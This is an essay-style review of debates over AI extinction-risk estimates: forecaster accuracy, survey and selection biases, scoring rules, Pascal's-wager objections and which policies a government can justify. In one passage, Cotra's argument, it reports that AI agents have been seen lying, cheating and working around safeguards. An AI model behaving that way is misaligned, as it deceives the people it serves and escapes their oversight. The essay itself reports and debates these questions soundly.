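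| Risk if AI progress is fast | only if progress is fast | nobody will see the risk under slower progress |

If no AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, the logarithmic score for AIRO's 0.47% forecast will be less than 0.002 below the score for LEAP's 0.3%. AIRO will make about 52 forecasts a year of a catastrophe within the next 12 months, but this repetition won't help much because nearly the same events will settle them all.

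Forecasts of smaller incidents are more promising as a test. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that, if an AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, it will happen by 2031. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts expected $35 billion in 2028 with slow AI progress and $50 billion with rapid progress. AIRO's models could answer many questions like these, and within a few years an evaluator could see which forecasters exaggerate moderate harms from AI, though not which exaggerate the risk of extinction.

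### What AI forecasters have yet to prove

Alexander returned to the subject in November after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists kinds of questions on which AI systems may do worse than they do on ordinary ones. AIRO depends on several of the kinds listed.

Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens. About a year earlier, the Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed partly to misunderstand the idea. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. A new test should give a better measure within months. Until then, there is little reason to trust AIRO's factor of 1.42 as much as the ForecastBench results might suggest.

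A government usually needs more than a conditional forecast, because it wants to know what its own action would cause. Suppose a model forecasts more AI accidents in countries with strict AI laws. Those countries may have passed the laws because accidents were already common, so the forecast could be accurate even if the laws reduced accidents. One remedy is to forecast every combination of the other relevant facts and compare cases that differ only in the law. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast but only moderately expensive for an AI system. No study shows how well this works. The Institute is testing the idea with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. Researchers cannot replay the real world this way, so they can never fully check AIRO's preliminary forecasts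 for different policies.

Alexander's remaining question is whether AI systems can forecast AI progress. Like humans, they have tended to underestimate it. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some of the experts he spoke to don't see a special problem with AI forecasts. But these forecasters were badly wrong about the next few months, and any estimate of catastrophe by 2050 depends on assumptions about AI progress over the next 24 years.

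### Whether any of this answers the essay

The new AI forecasters don't supply the past cases, trustworthy model or relevant track record that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing for extinction. De Neufville thinks the forecasters' greatest advantage over people is their ability to base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. That ability helps least when there are no relevant frequencies. AIRO's 6% is a subjective probability, and its models can find the XPT's and LEAP's published figures by searching the web.

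AIRO partly meets the essay's standard for forecasters, since its forecasts come with reasons and sources. The questions are also the same every week, so a reader can see the figures change. But when a newer model replaces an old one, the median can move even if the world has stayed the same, and with only four models, one replacement can matter. A government that relied on the dashboard would also lose the structured discussion that Harford values in forecasting, which makes experts and decision makers think a problem through.

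The results for AI milestones fit less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such forecasts are more achievable. Forecasters with excellent records in other areas repeatedly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. A few people did well, but Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, doubts that their skill will carry over to future forecasts. Nardo reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. His technical forecasts mostly held up, but those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Nardo thinks those subjects will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

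Faster progress than expected is still some evidence of greater danger. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so anyone who shares their reasoning should worry more after the past two years. How much more they should worry depends on the factor of five, which is a judgement that no milestone has tested.

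## Reasons the estimates may be too high or too low

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters may well share a bias about AI, and that it probably inflates their estimates. A few elections would expose election forecasters who habitually favoured incumbents, but there will be no series of extinctions to expose a shared bias about AI. The best available check is to compare groups that the supposed bias should affect to different degrees.

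### Who becomes a researcher or a forecaster

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will change the world for the worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people with a high p(doom) may be more inclined to take up forecasting, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and worries a lot about existential risk.

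The XPT allows a rough test, because some of its experts worked on other dangers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists the groups' median estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2100: 0.38% for superforecasters, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for specialists in existential risk generally. The last group gave the highest figure, as proponents of the argument would expect. But the nuclear and biological experts were much closer to the AI experts than to the superforecasters, so belief in the power of AI can't be the main reason for the gap. The main reason might be a general inclination to worry about catastrophes. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This fits the proponents' suspicion about experts better than their suspicion about forecasters, since the superforecasters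 had few such ties and gave the lowest estimates.

People who work on AI safety are more worried than other AI experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, experts rated how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the survey with the 25% median, pointed out that people who think advanced AI is very far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

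But learning the arguments could produce the same pattern. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. The difference gives some idea of the combined size of the two effects. Even if selection caused all of it, that would explain less than a factor of two.

### Reinforcement and signalling

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber in which a high p(doom) seems to have become a sign of identity and commitment. They recommend a study of its habits of thought, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, led by their Princeton colleague Shazeda Ahmed. Ahmed and colleagues examine the community's online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who comes to depend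 on this one community for reading, career and research. The student reads about superintelligence in a student group, chooses a career with the forum discussions in mind, joins a company that builds language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain how the community sustains itself, not to measure how far off its estimates are, though a belief could strengthen itself in such a setting. The community's institutions have also attracted low estimates. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which gives a figure of 1.6%, was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, whose grants strengthened the community, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

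*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measures the effect of about an hour of persuasion on an audience's estimates. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper, argued at Harvard that sufficiently advanced AI threatens everyone with extinction, then took questions from a moderator and the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among those who had known a little about the subject and by 3 points among those who had known a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

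So a single event can noticeably change newcomers' estimates, whether by teaching them something or by pressing them to agree. The results give less support to the idea that continued exposure keeps raising estimates. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well did not give significantly higher estimates than people who barely knew them. But this is weak evidence against an echo chamber, because everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title.

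There is even less evidence on signalling. The high estimates in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of AI safety researchers, puzzled some readers. One suggested explanation was that respondents knew the person running the survey thought the risk was high, and leaned towards agreeing. Nobody in that discussion could confirm this. A proper test would compare what the same people say publicly and anonymously.

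### Who answers surveys

In 2023 the AI Impacts survey went to more than 18,000 working email addresses, and 15% replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the estimates are too high. Scientific American found well-known people who did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, partly because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected the survey would miss busy senior people.

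*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond to its survey as the average recipient. This made little difference to the results, since 59% of the highly cited respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, compared with 58% of all respondents.

Refusals like Dietterich's are harder to rule out. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who started reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. This matched the median for all respondents, so the headline figure can't be due to committed worriers. However, sceptics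 who refused to take part would be missing from both groups.

Non-response bias could easily have inflated the 5% median, but it could hardly account for all of the concern among researchers. If researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up about half of all researchers, rather than the 58% found among respondents. Any stronger bias would push the median below 5%, and response rates differed by more than this factor between academia and industry. But even if the more concerned researchers were twice as likely to respond, 41% of all researchers would still give at least 5%, and 27% would give at least 10%.

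*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an early survey in which the researchers picked 28 people who had not replied, at random, and pressed them by email to respond. Three did, and all expected human-level AI sooner than the average respondent in their group. Three people are too few to prove anything, and the question was about when human-level AI would arrive, not about extinction.

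Rounding could also inflate the answers. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* guessed that many people write 5% when they mean "small chance, don't know". In response to this kind of worry, Grace argues that someone who thought the chance was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

Some people well outside the AI field are also concerned. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 40% of the national security professionals surveyed gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more. That threshold is far below extinction, and the Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

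### Whether scoring rewards high estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up. They conclude that a forecaster with a range of estimates should rationally report the higher end, because the score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily. But in a footnote to that claim, they say the forecaster has an incentive to report the mean.

The footnote is correct. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and considers each equally likely. The median is 1% and the mean is 3.7%. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Averaging this over the three possible values of p simply replaces p with their mean, m:

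m ln q + (1 − m) ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q = m. The table shows the forecaster's expected scores for three possible reports. Higher logarithmic scores and lower Brier scores are better.

| Report | Position in the range | Expected logarithmic score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | median | −0.180 | 0.0364 |
| **3.7%** | **mean** | **−0.158** | **0.0356** |
| 10% | high end | −0.187 | 0.0396 |

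Reporting the high end is worse than reporting the median under either score. The lopsided range raises the report above the median. The harsh penalty isn't the cause, because the Brier score has no infinite penalty and still rewards reporting the mean. For a very pessimistic forecaster who thinks 50%, 90% and 99% equally likely, the same incentive lowers the figure from the median of 90% to the mean of about 80%.

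A government that compares costs with expected harm needs the mean anyway, so it would have no reason to correct the 3.7% downwards.

The scoring incentive hardly applied to the published extinction estimates. Surveys don't score respondents for accuracy, and on extinction questions the XPT rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may not respond to scoring incentives when the outcome is so far away.

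### Pressures towards low estimates

The essay doesn't list reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Several are easy to think of, though most are arguments and not findings.

Cautious professionals have a reason to keep quiet about extinction risk or lower their estimates of it. They can look foolish for decades if they warn of extinction and nothing happens, whereas nobody would be left to reproach them if they wrongly dismissed the danger. Coxon's complaint that senior people admit their fear only in private is consistent with this, but it is one man's account and concerns public statements more than anonymous surveys.

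Careers could also push estimates down. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that career selection may make AI researchers' estimates too low, presumably because people who think the work might kill everyone tend to avoid it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection into the field has the opposite effect, and both effects could be real. Employees whose savings are in their company's shares also have a reason to believe that its products are safe.

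If commercial interests strongly biased the estimates in either direction, researchers in industry and academia should give different answers. In the AI Impacts survey, both groups gave a median of 5%. This comparison provides little evidence about the few companies at the frontier, but it shows no sign of a strong commercial bias across the field.

The estimates may also be too low because people treat unprecedented events as impossible. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is consistent with this habit, but a person can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still judge the risk of extinction correctly.

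### Whether AI companies gain from talk of doom

Some critics think commercial interest mostly favours high estimates. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes ways to profit from fear of AI. Investors may pay more for a technology that sounds powerful enough to destroy the world. Frightened legislators may impose rules that burden a company's competitors, including those who release open models. A company can also present itself as the safe alternative. Ng has also seen people start with mild warnings, receive praise and attention, and become more alarmist over time.

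In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on the public. In his view, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so journalists accept their warnings without asking where the claims come from.

Fear of AI is much older than the AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of a coming "catastrophe" in which machines dominate people. Ball acknowledges that Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings years ago. The actions of individuals don't fit a commercial motive well either. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence would be a poor way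 to advertise the company as a safe alternative. Within two days of Coxon's posts, politicians were calling for a pause or a treaty.

These objections show that profit can't explain all the warnings, though some companies may still gain from them. Ball could reply that sincerity proves little, since he thinks the technologists have come to believe their own myth. A motive for making a claim is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Ng accepts that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about what a policy would do.

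### The authors' rule about the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor leave underestimation out of their essay mainly because they think the burden of evidence falls more heavily on people who use high estimates to justify policies that restrict freedom. Those people must defend their estimates against the charge that they are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor say underestimation would deserve the same scrutiny if people demanded restrictions because the risk was low.

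The principle of public justification gives the rule a respectable basis, but the rule settles only who has to produce evidence. If that side fails to produce it, the estimates could still be too high or too low.

Leaving out downward biases matters because the argument includes the factual claim that the estimates may be systematically too high. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and two biases each double people's estimates while two others each halve them. The biases cancel out, so the published estimate is 1%. A reviewer who looks only for upward biases will find two, divide by four and get 0.25%. Nobody knows the real sizes of the biases in p(doom), so a list of upward biases can be a reason to suspect a high estimate but not to replace it with a lower one.

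A commenter on the essay objected to the same one-sidedness in its policy advice. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter thought governments should also make sure those policies help if the risk is high.

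## Whether a government may act on a disputed probability

Governments often have to decide whether to accept a certain loss to prevent a harm that may never happen. The standard method is to compare the expected values of the options. An official multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $50 million counts as a loss of $5 million. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this a principled way to use probabilities, but they think it becomes dangerous when the probability is a guess and the possible harm is human extinction.

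### Eight million lives or 820

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. In September he announced a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers wrote in October that mathematicians should help because, if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

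The world has about 8.2 billion people, so lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, such as from 5% to 4.9%, would save about 8.2 million lives in expectation. If a "0.1%" reduction instead means removing a thousandth of a 5% risk, it would save only about 410,000.

The table repeats the calculation with reductions a hundred and ten thousand times smaller. The last column values each life at $2.2 million, the rate AIRO uses to compare deaths with financial losses.

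| Fall in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1 points) | 8.2 million | $18 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | $180 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 820 | $1.8 billion |

The justified spending would range from more than half of annual US economic output in the top row to the cost of a large hospital in the bottom row.

People who discuss AI risk give very different probabilities of extinction. *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the probability of doom at a few percent, says 30% doesn't sound crazy, and concludes that people must do more "whatever the numbers are precisely". A commenter replied that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in ten million. If the commenter is right, eliminating the risk would save 820 lives in expectation. The difference between 3% and one in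 ten million therefore matters a great deal, even though the difference between 3% and 30% may not.

The calculation also depends on how much the remedy reduces the risk of extinction, and nobody has measured how much a group of mathematicians can reduce it. This uncertainty is tolerable for a cheap project. Even the bottom row would cover the costs of a small institute many times over, if the institute achieved the assumed reduction. But Tsimerman himself thinks something like an international treaty to slow AI development would do far more for safety, especially in the short term, and a treaty would also cost far more.

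Gowers is less worried than Tsimerman. He joined the institute's scientific advisory panel because he didn't know how worried he should be, and because the stakes are so high that he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He had avoided the question for a while. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years. He says that view isn't extreme in some circles. He now hopes to nudge readers towards taking the danger seriously, but says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

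Gowers is firmer about bad reasons for dismissing the danger. In January 2025 his main argument was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now counts this among the first responses people think of, to which worried researchers have long had replies, and he thinks sceptics need to answer those replies. Gowers could join an advisory panel without settling on a probability, but doing so doesn't restrict anyone else's freedom.

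### When the comparison with Pascal's wager is fair

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God is very unlikely to exist, because an infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning in arguments that count all the people who might ever live.

Benthall breaks risk down into the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. For extinction, what is exposed could include all human life until the sun burns out. If 130 million people are born every year for the next billion years, that makes 1.3 × 10¹⁷ lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in ten million would save 820 lives in expectation if we count only people alive today, but 13 billion if we count those future births.

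When the stakes are large enough, almost any probability leads to the same conclusion. If they are infinite, every probability above zero does, and the calculation can't be used to rank dangers, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction comes out exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance. The comparison with Pascal is fair for arguments of this kind.

It doesn't fit an estimate of 1% or 10%. Suppose a measure costs $20 billion and cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth, and count only people alive today. If the risk is 1%, the measure saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, at about $2,400 each. If the risk is 0.01%, each life costs about $240,000, still far below AIRO's valuation. If the risk is one in ten million, each life costs about $240 million, and the government should spend the money elsewhere. Whether the measure is worth funding depends on the probability, as it should, and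 the calculation doesn't rely on infinite stakes or future generations.

The comparison fits higher estimates even less well. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Critics may doubt his evidence, but he isn't relying on a tiny probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications, such as raising spending on prevention by orders of magnitude and considering a halt to AI development. But they object that no method supports the 1% figure. This objection is separate from their complaint about Pascal, which they make under the same heading, and it is stronger.

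A 1% estimate can still resemble Pascal's wager if people choose it only because a lower one would sound arrogant. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a short post by a philosopher, argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. It adds that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive superintelligence, and concludes that the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions. One commenter asked whether people should also give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being correct, since 1.2 billion people believe in it and the stakes are also very large. Another replied that supernatural claims conflict with the scientific picture of the world, while advanced AI does not, and that investors are putting enormous sums into building it.

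That reply is persuasive about whether anyone can build a superintelligence. But the post's 1% isn't a probability of extinction. Someone who accepts it and thinks humanity would have a nine-in-ten chance of surviving a superintelligence should put the risk of extinction at about 0.1%. Another commenter objected that nobody can usefully research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. If that is true, safety research would have no effect and wouldn't be worth funding, however large the risk.

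### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to be able to explain the forecasts they act on, because people can't ignore a law. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anybody an explanation, since people can ignore the odds. An official can't explain a probability that the forecaster never explained, and if the probability rests only on one person's feeling, someone who feels differently can reasonably reject it.

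They think explanation matters most when a policy is costly and some people bear much more of the cost than others. A restriction on open models could ruin a small company that builds on them while helping a rival that sells access to a closed model.

This argument only rules out using the extinction probability to justify a policy. An official could still restrict a model because it helped testers plan a serious cyberattack, and the public could examine that evidence whatever they think about extinction.

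The argument also goes beyond expected value. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser explain that classical decision theory treats a well-supported 3% and a shaky 3% the same. But many people think it is wrong for public policy to cause harm without concrete justification. Friedman and Zeckhauser see the controversy over racial profiling as largely a dispute about this, because the police impose burdens on individuals without reliable signs that they are guilty.

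### People who did not agree to the risk

Restrictions can harm people, but a lack of restrictions might too. *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group PauseAI, asks whether readers would board a test flight if the engineers thought the plane had a 14% chance of crashing. The 14% is AI researchers' average estimate for "very bad outcomes", which include extinction but may not be limited to it. The analogy still works with a much lower figure, but it leaves out the worst feature of the real case, which is that people can't refuse the risk as a passenger can refuse to board. Coxon made the same complaint when he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", words that Tom's Hardware put in its headline.

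The most serious objection to the argument from public justification is that if people deserve reasons before the government limits what they can build, they also deserve reasons before it lets a company put their lives at risk. Someone who fears extinction could reasonably reject the explanation that companies are allowed to keep developing AI because nobody can calculate the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that anyone can allege a danger, and that a government can't restrict every activity somebody fears. That is a good answer when there is no evidence for the danger, as in their example of an alien landing. But it doesn't make inaction neutral, and it doesn't settle how much evidence a government should need to act when it has no reliable probability.

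They also apply their principle less strictly to milder policies, such as preparing for economic disruption. This is sensible, since few laws would survive if every reasonable person had a veto, but it means that the evidence a policy needs depends on how mild the policy is. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes the scientist Michael Nielsen's remark that the fire code is expensive and many people dislike it, but that it provides a form of collective safety. Builders who dislike the code can look up how often buildings burn down, so the example shows that people will pay for one another's safety when such records exist, but not that they would do so without them.

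Aryeh Englander raised a different problem in a comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. He was willing to accept that the forecasts are unreliable, but he thought the uncertainty also applied to arguments against restriction. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase it? He added that it wasn't clear to him whether restriction or its opposite was the right approach.

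Suppose a restriction has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected effect is to lower the risk by 0.02 points, which saves 1.6 million lives. If the two chances are equal, the expected effect is zero, and if they are reversed, the restriction causes 1.6 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor can't confidently tell which of these cases is true from the kind of evidence they accept. They could drop the claim and keep the rest of their argument, because those who want restrictions would still have the burden of proof.

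### Cotra on evidence that arrives too slowly

Ajeya Cotra is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, but she is more sympathetic to their essay than most people who share her fears. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science with the courts. A court excludes rumours about where a defendant was, even though they can be useful evidence, and science likewise excludes arguments that might persuade a careful individual. Both reach the truth more slowly this way, but people who started with different beliefs can agree on what the evidence has established without having to rely on the personal virtue of those involved.

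She disagrees strongly with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk itself. But she expects that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be much more likely to produce vaccine bans and other destructive policies than thoughtful rules for AI. Similarly, she argues that if courts gave up their strict rules, the state would probably be freer to punish people it found inconvenient.

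Cotra illustrates the harm of waiting for scientific consensus with Svante Arrhenius, who in 1896 first estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. She says consensus came about eighty years later. She writes that his claims were speculative, and that "speculative" shouldn't mean "obviously wrong". Price (2023), a philosopher who was once academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, similarly criticises writing that dismisses extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk". The Arrhenius example is a little too convenient, because he turned out to be right. A government in 1896 would also have had to consider many speculative claims that turned out to be wrong.

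Cotra fears that conservative standards "have a serious chance of getting us killed" when applied to AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year made experienced programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, the experiment no longer worked, because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on rather than risk having to do their normal tasks without AI.

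Still, Cotra thinks researchers have a chance of agreeing on enough facts to support serious technical standards in time. Companies have built AI agents, connected them to the internet and let them run unsupervised, so whether anyone would do this is no longer a guess. The public has seen thousands of examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. Cotra doesn't expect evidence as strong as that linking tobacco to lung cancer, but she hopes a consensus could form as quickly as AI advances. A reader asked how large she thought that chance was, and how likely she thought human extinction was before 2040.

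Her position is uncomfortable but coherent. She wants to keep the standards because she worries about what governments would do without them, and she wants to produce evidence faster so that keeping them doesn't lead to disaster. Irving is less hopeful. As his title suggests, he thinks the answers to the most important questions will come too late.

### How governments already use judged probabilities

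In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide what to do about a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, recount the discussion. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at up to 95%, and the deputy director of intelligence put it at 60%. Most people said about 80%, but some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that his advisers were offering "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and concluded that the odds were about even. He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there.

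Governments do act on disputed probabilities. Before the bin Laden raid, the highest estimate of the probability that he was there was about three times the lowest. The raid's success doesn't show which estimate was best, since his presence is compatible with all of them.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single figure when someone has to choose between actions. If one urn gives a 40% chance of drawing a winning marble and another gives 80%, a person who can't tell them apart and picks one at random has a 60% chance of winning. Someone who finds two estimates equally plausible should likewise act on their average. In an interview broadcast by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that the clearest briefing would have given Obama a single likelihood, such as 65%, followed by the range of opinion and how much the estimate might soon change. He thought Obama's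 even odds gave too much weight to the lowest and least credible estimates.

Officials aren't especially good with probabilities. ScienceBlog describes research in which half the national security officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two estimates consistently added up to more than 100%, although both claims can't be true. Officials tended to favour whichever claim they were asked about. Asking them whether AI will cause extinction might have the same effect.

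*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) draws on nearly 400 declassified US intelligence estimates and concludes that agencies have sometimes made matters worse by trying to remove uncertainty instead of describing it.

US nuclear regulators went on using a risk analysis method to look for weak points in reactors after they stopped trusting the overall figure it had produced. In 1975 a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the risk of reactor accidents by tracing how failures of pumps, valves and other parts could combine. A later review found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. The study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979.

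This suggests that models like Carlsmith's can be useful even if nobody trusts the overall probability, because they show which steps matter most. The parallel is limited, because engineers have records of how often valves fail and nobody has comparable records for most of Carlsmith's steps.

### Three kinds of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish a probability from the confidence that people should place in it. They divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how much new information might change the estimate. In one of their experiments, each part separately influenced how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In another, people with no special experience could consistently tell the three parts apart.

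A probability estimate is reliable, in one sense, if it depends on evidence about the case rather than on what the analyst believed beforehand. An analyst's estimate that a candidate has a 50% chance of winning is reliable if it comes from a rigorous study that found an even race, but not if the analyst chose 50% because they knew nothing about the race.

In 2007 Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, briefed President Bush on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Hayden had no doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but he could offer that conclusion only with low confidence because he couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to attack, because his policy required an imminent threat. Friedman and Zeckhauser contrast this with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Intelligence reports published before that invasion failed to make clear how much their conclusions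 about nuclear weapons depended on prior beliefs.

These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor, since a high probability did not persuade Bush to attack in 2007, and acting on one in 2003 did great damage. But most restrictions on AI would do far less harm than a military attack if they turned out to be unnecessary. Estimates of extinction by AI do badly on this measure because they depend heavily on what people already believed. Sceptics and concerned experts studied the same arguments for eight weeks and hardly changed their estimates.

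Good evidence doesn't always narrow the range of reasonable opinion. Climate scientists base their projections on detailed simulations, but different models and data can still give substantially different results. Estimates of AI risk have no comparable simulations or data behind them. The middle half of estimates from the XPT's AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a proportionally far wider spread than among Obama's advisers.

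An estimate's **responsiveness to new information** helps a government decide whether to act now or wait. Suppose a $20 billion remedy would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster that the government thinks is 3% likely. Buying the remedy now has an expected gain of $10 billion. But suppose a study will move the estimate to either 0.5% or 5.5% within a year, with equal chances. The government can wait and buy only if the estimate rises to 5.5%, which raises the expected gain to $17.5 billion. Waiting is better unless the delay adds more than $7.5 billion in expected harm. If the study could move the estimate only to 2.8% or 3.2%, the government would buy the remedy either way, so waiting would have no benefit.

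Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI extinction forecasts do poorly on the first two measures, and they don't mention the third. Elsewhere in the essay, they argue that hardly any evidence could change people's minds about the risk. The follow-up to the XPT supports this, since the answer to even one of its best short-run questions would have closed little of the gap between the two sides. But if new evidence won't change the estimates, a government has less to gain by waiting for it. Cotra's hope that researchers can agree in time is a better reason to wait, but only if the evidence arrives before the danger.

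## Policies that do not depend on one number

A government that distrusts every estimate of p(doom) still has to decide what to do about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor propose looking for policies that help whether the risk of extinction is large or negligible. They set out the details in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

They think a compromise that adopts half of each side's programme would fail because some of the policies work against each other. Limiting powerful models to a few organisations might help contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates power, which makes exploitation and abuse by people more likely. Releasing models openly makes such abuse less likely but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They therefore start with measures that both sides could support.

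### Measures that help either way

Their general term for these measures is resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb a shock and keep working. They describe three groups as "no regret" policies:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- preparing to act later, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, more technical experts in government and international cooperation
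- building defences now, including early warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI themselves

A fourth group of policies consists of more competition, open model releases and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor say these would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend these policies anyway and want governments to be ready to change course. This part of their programme still depends on the disputed probability of superintelligence.

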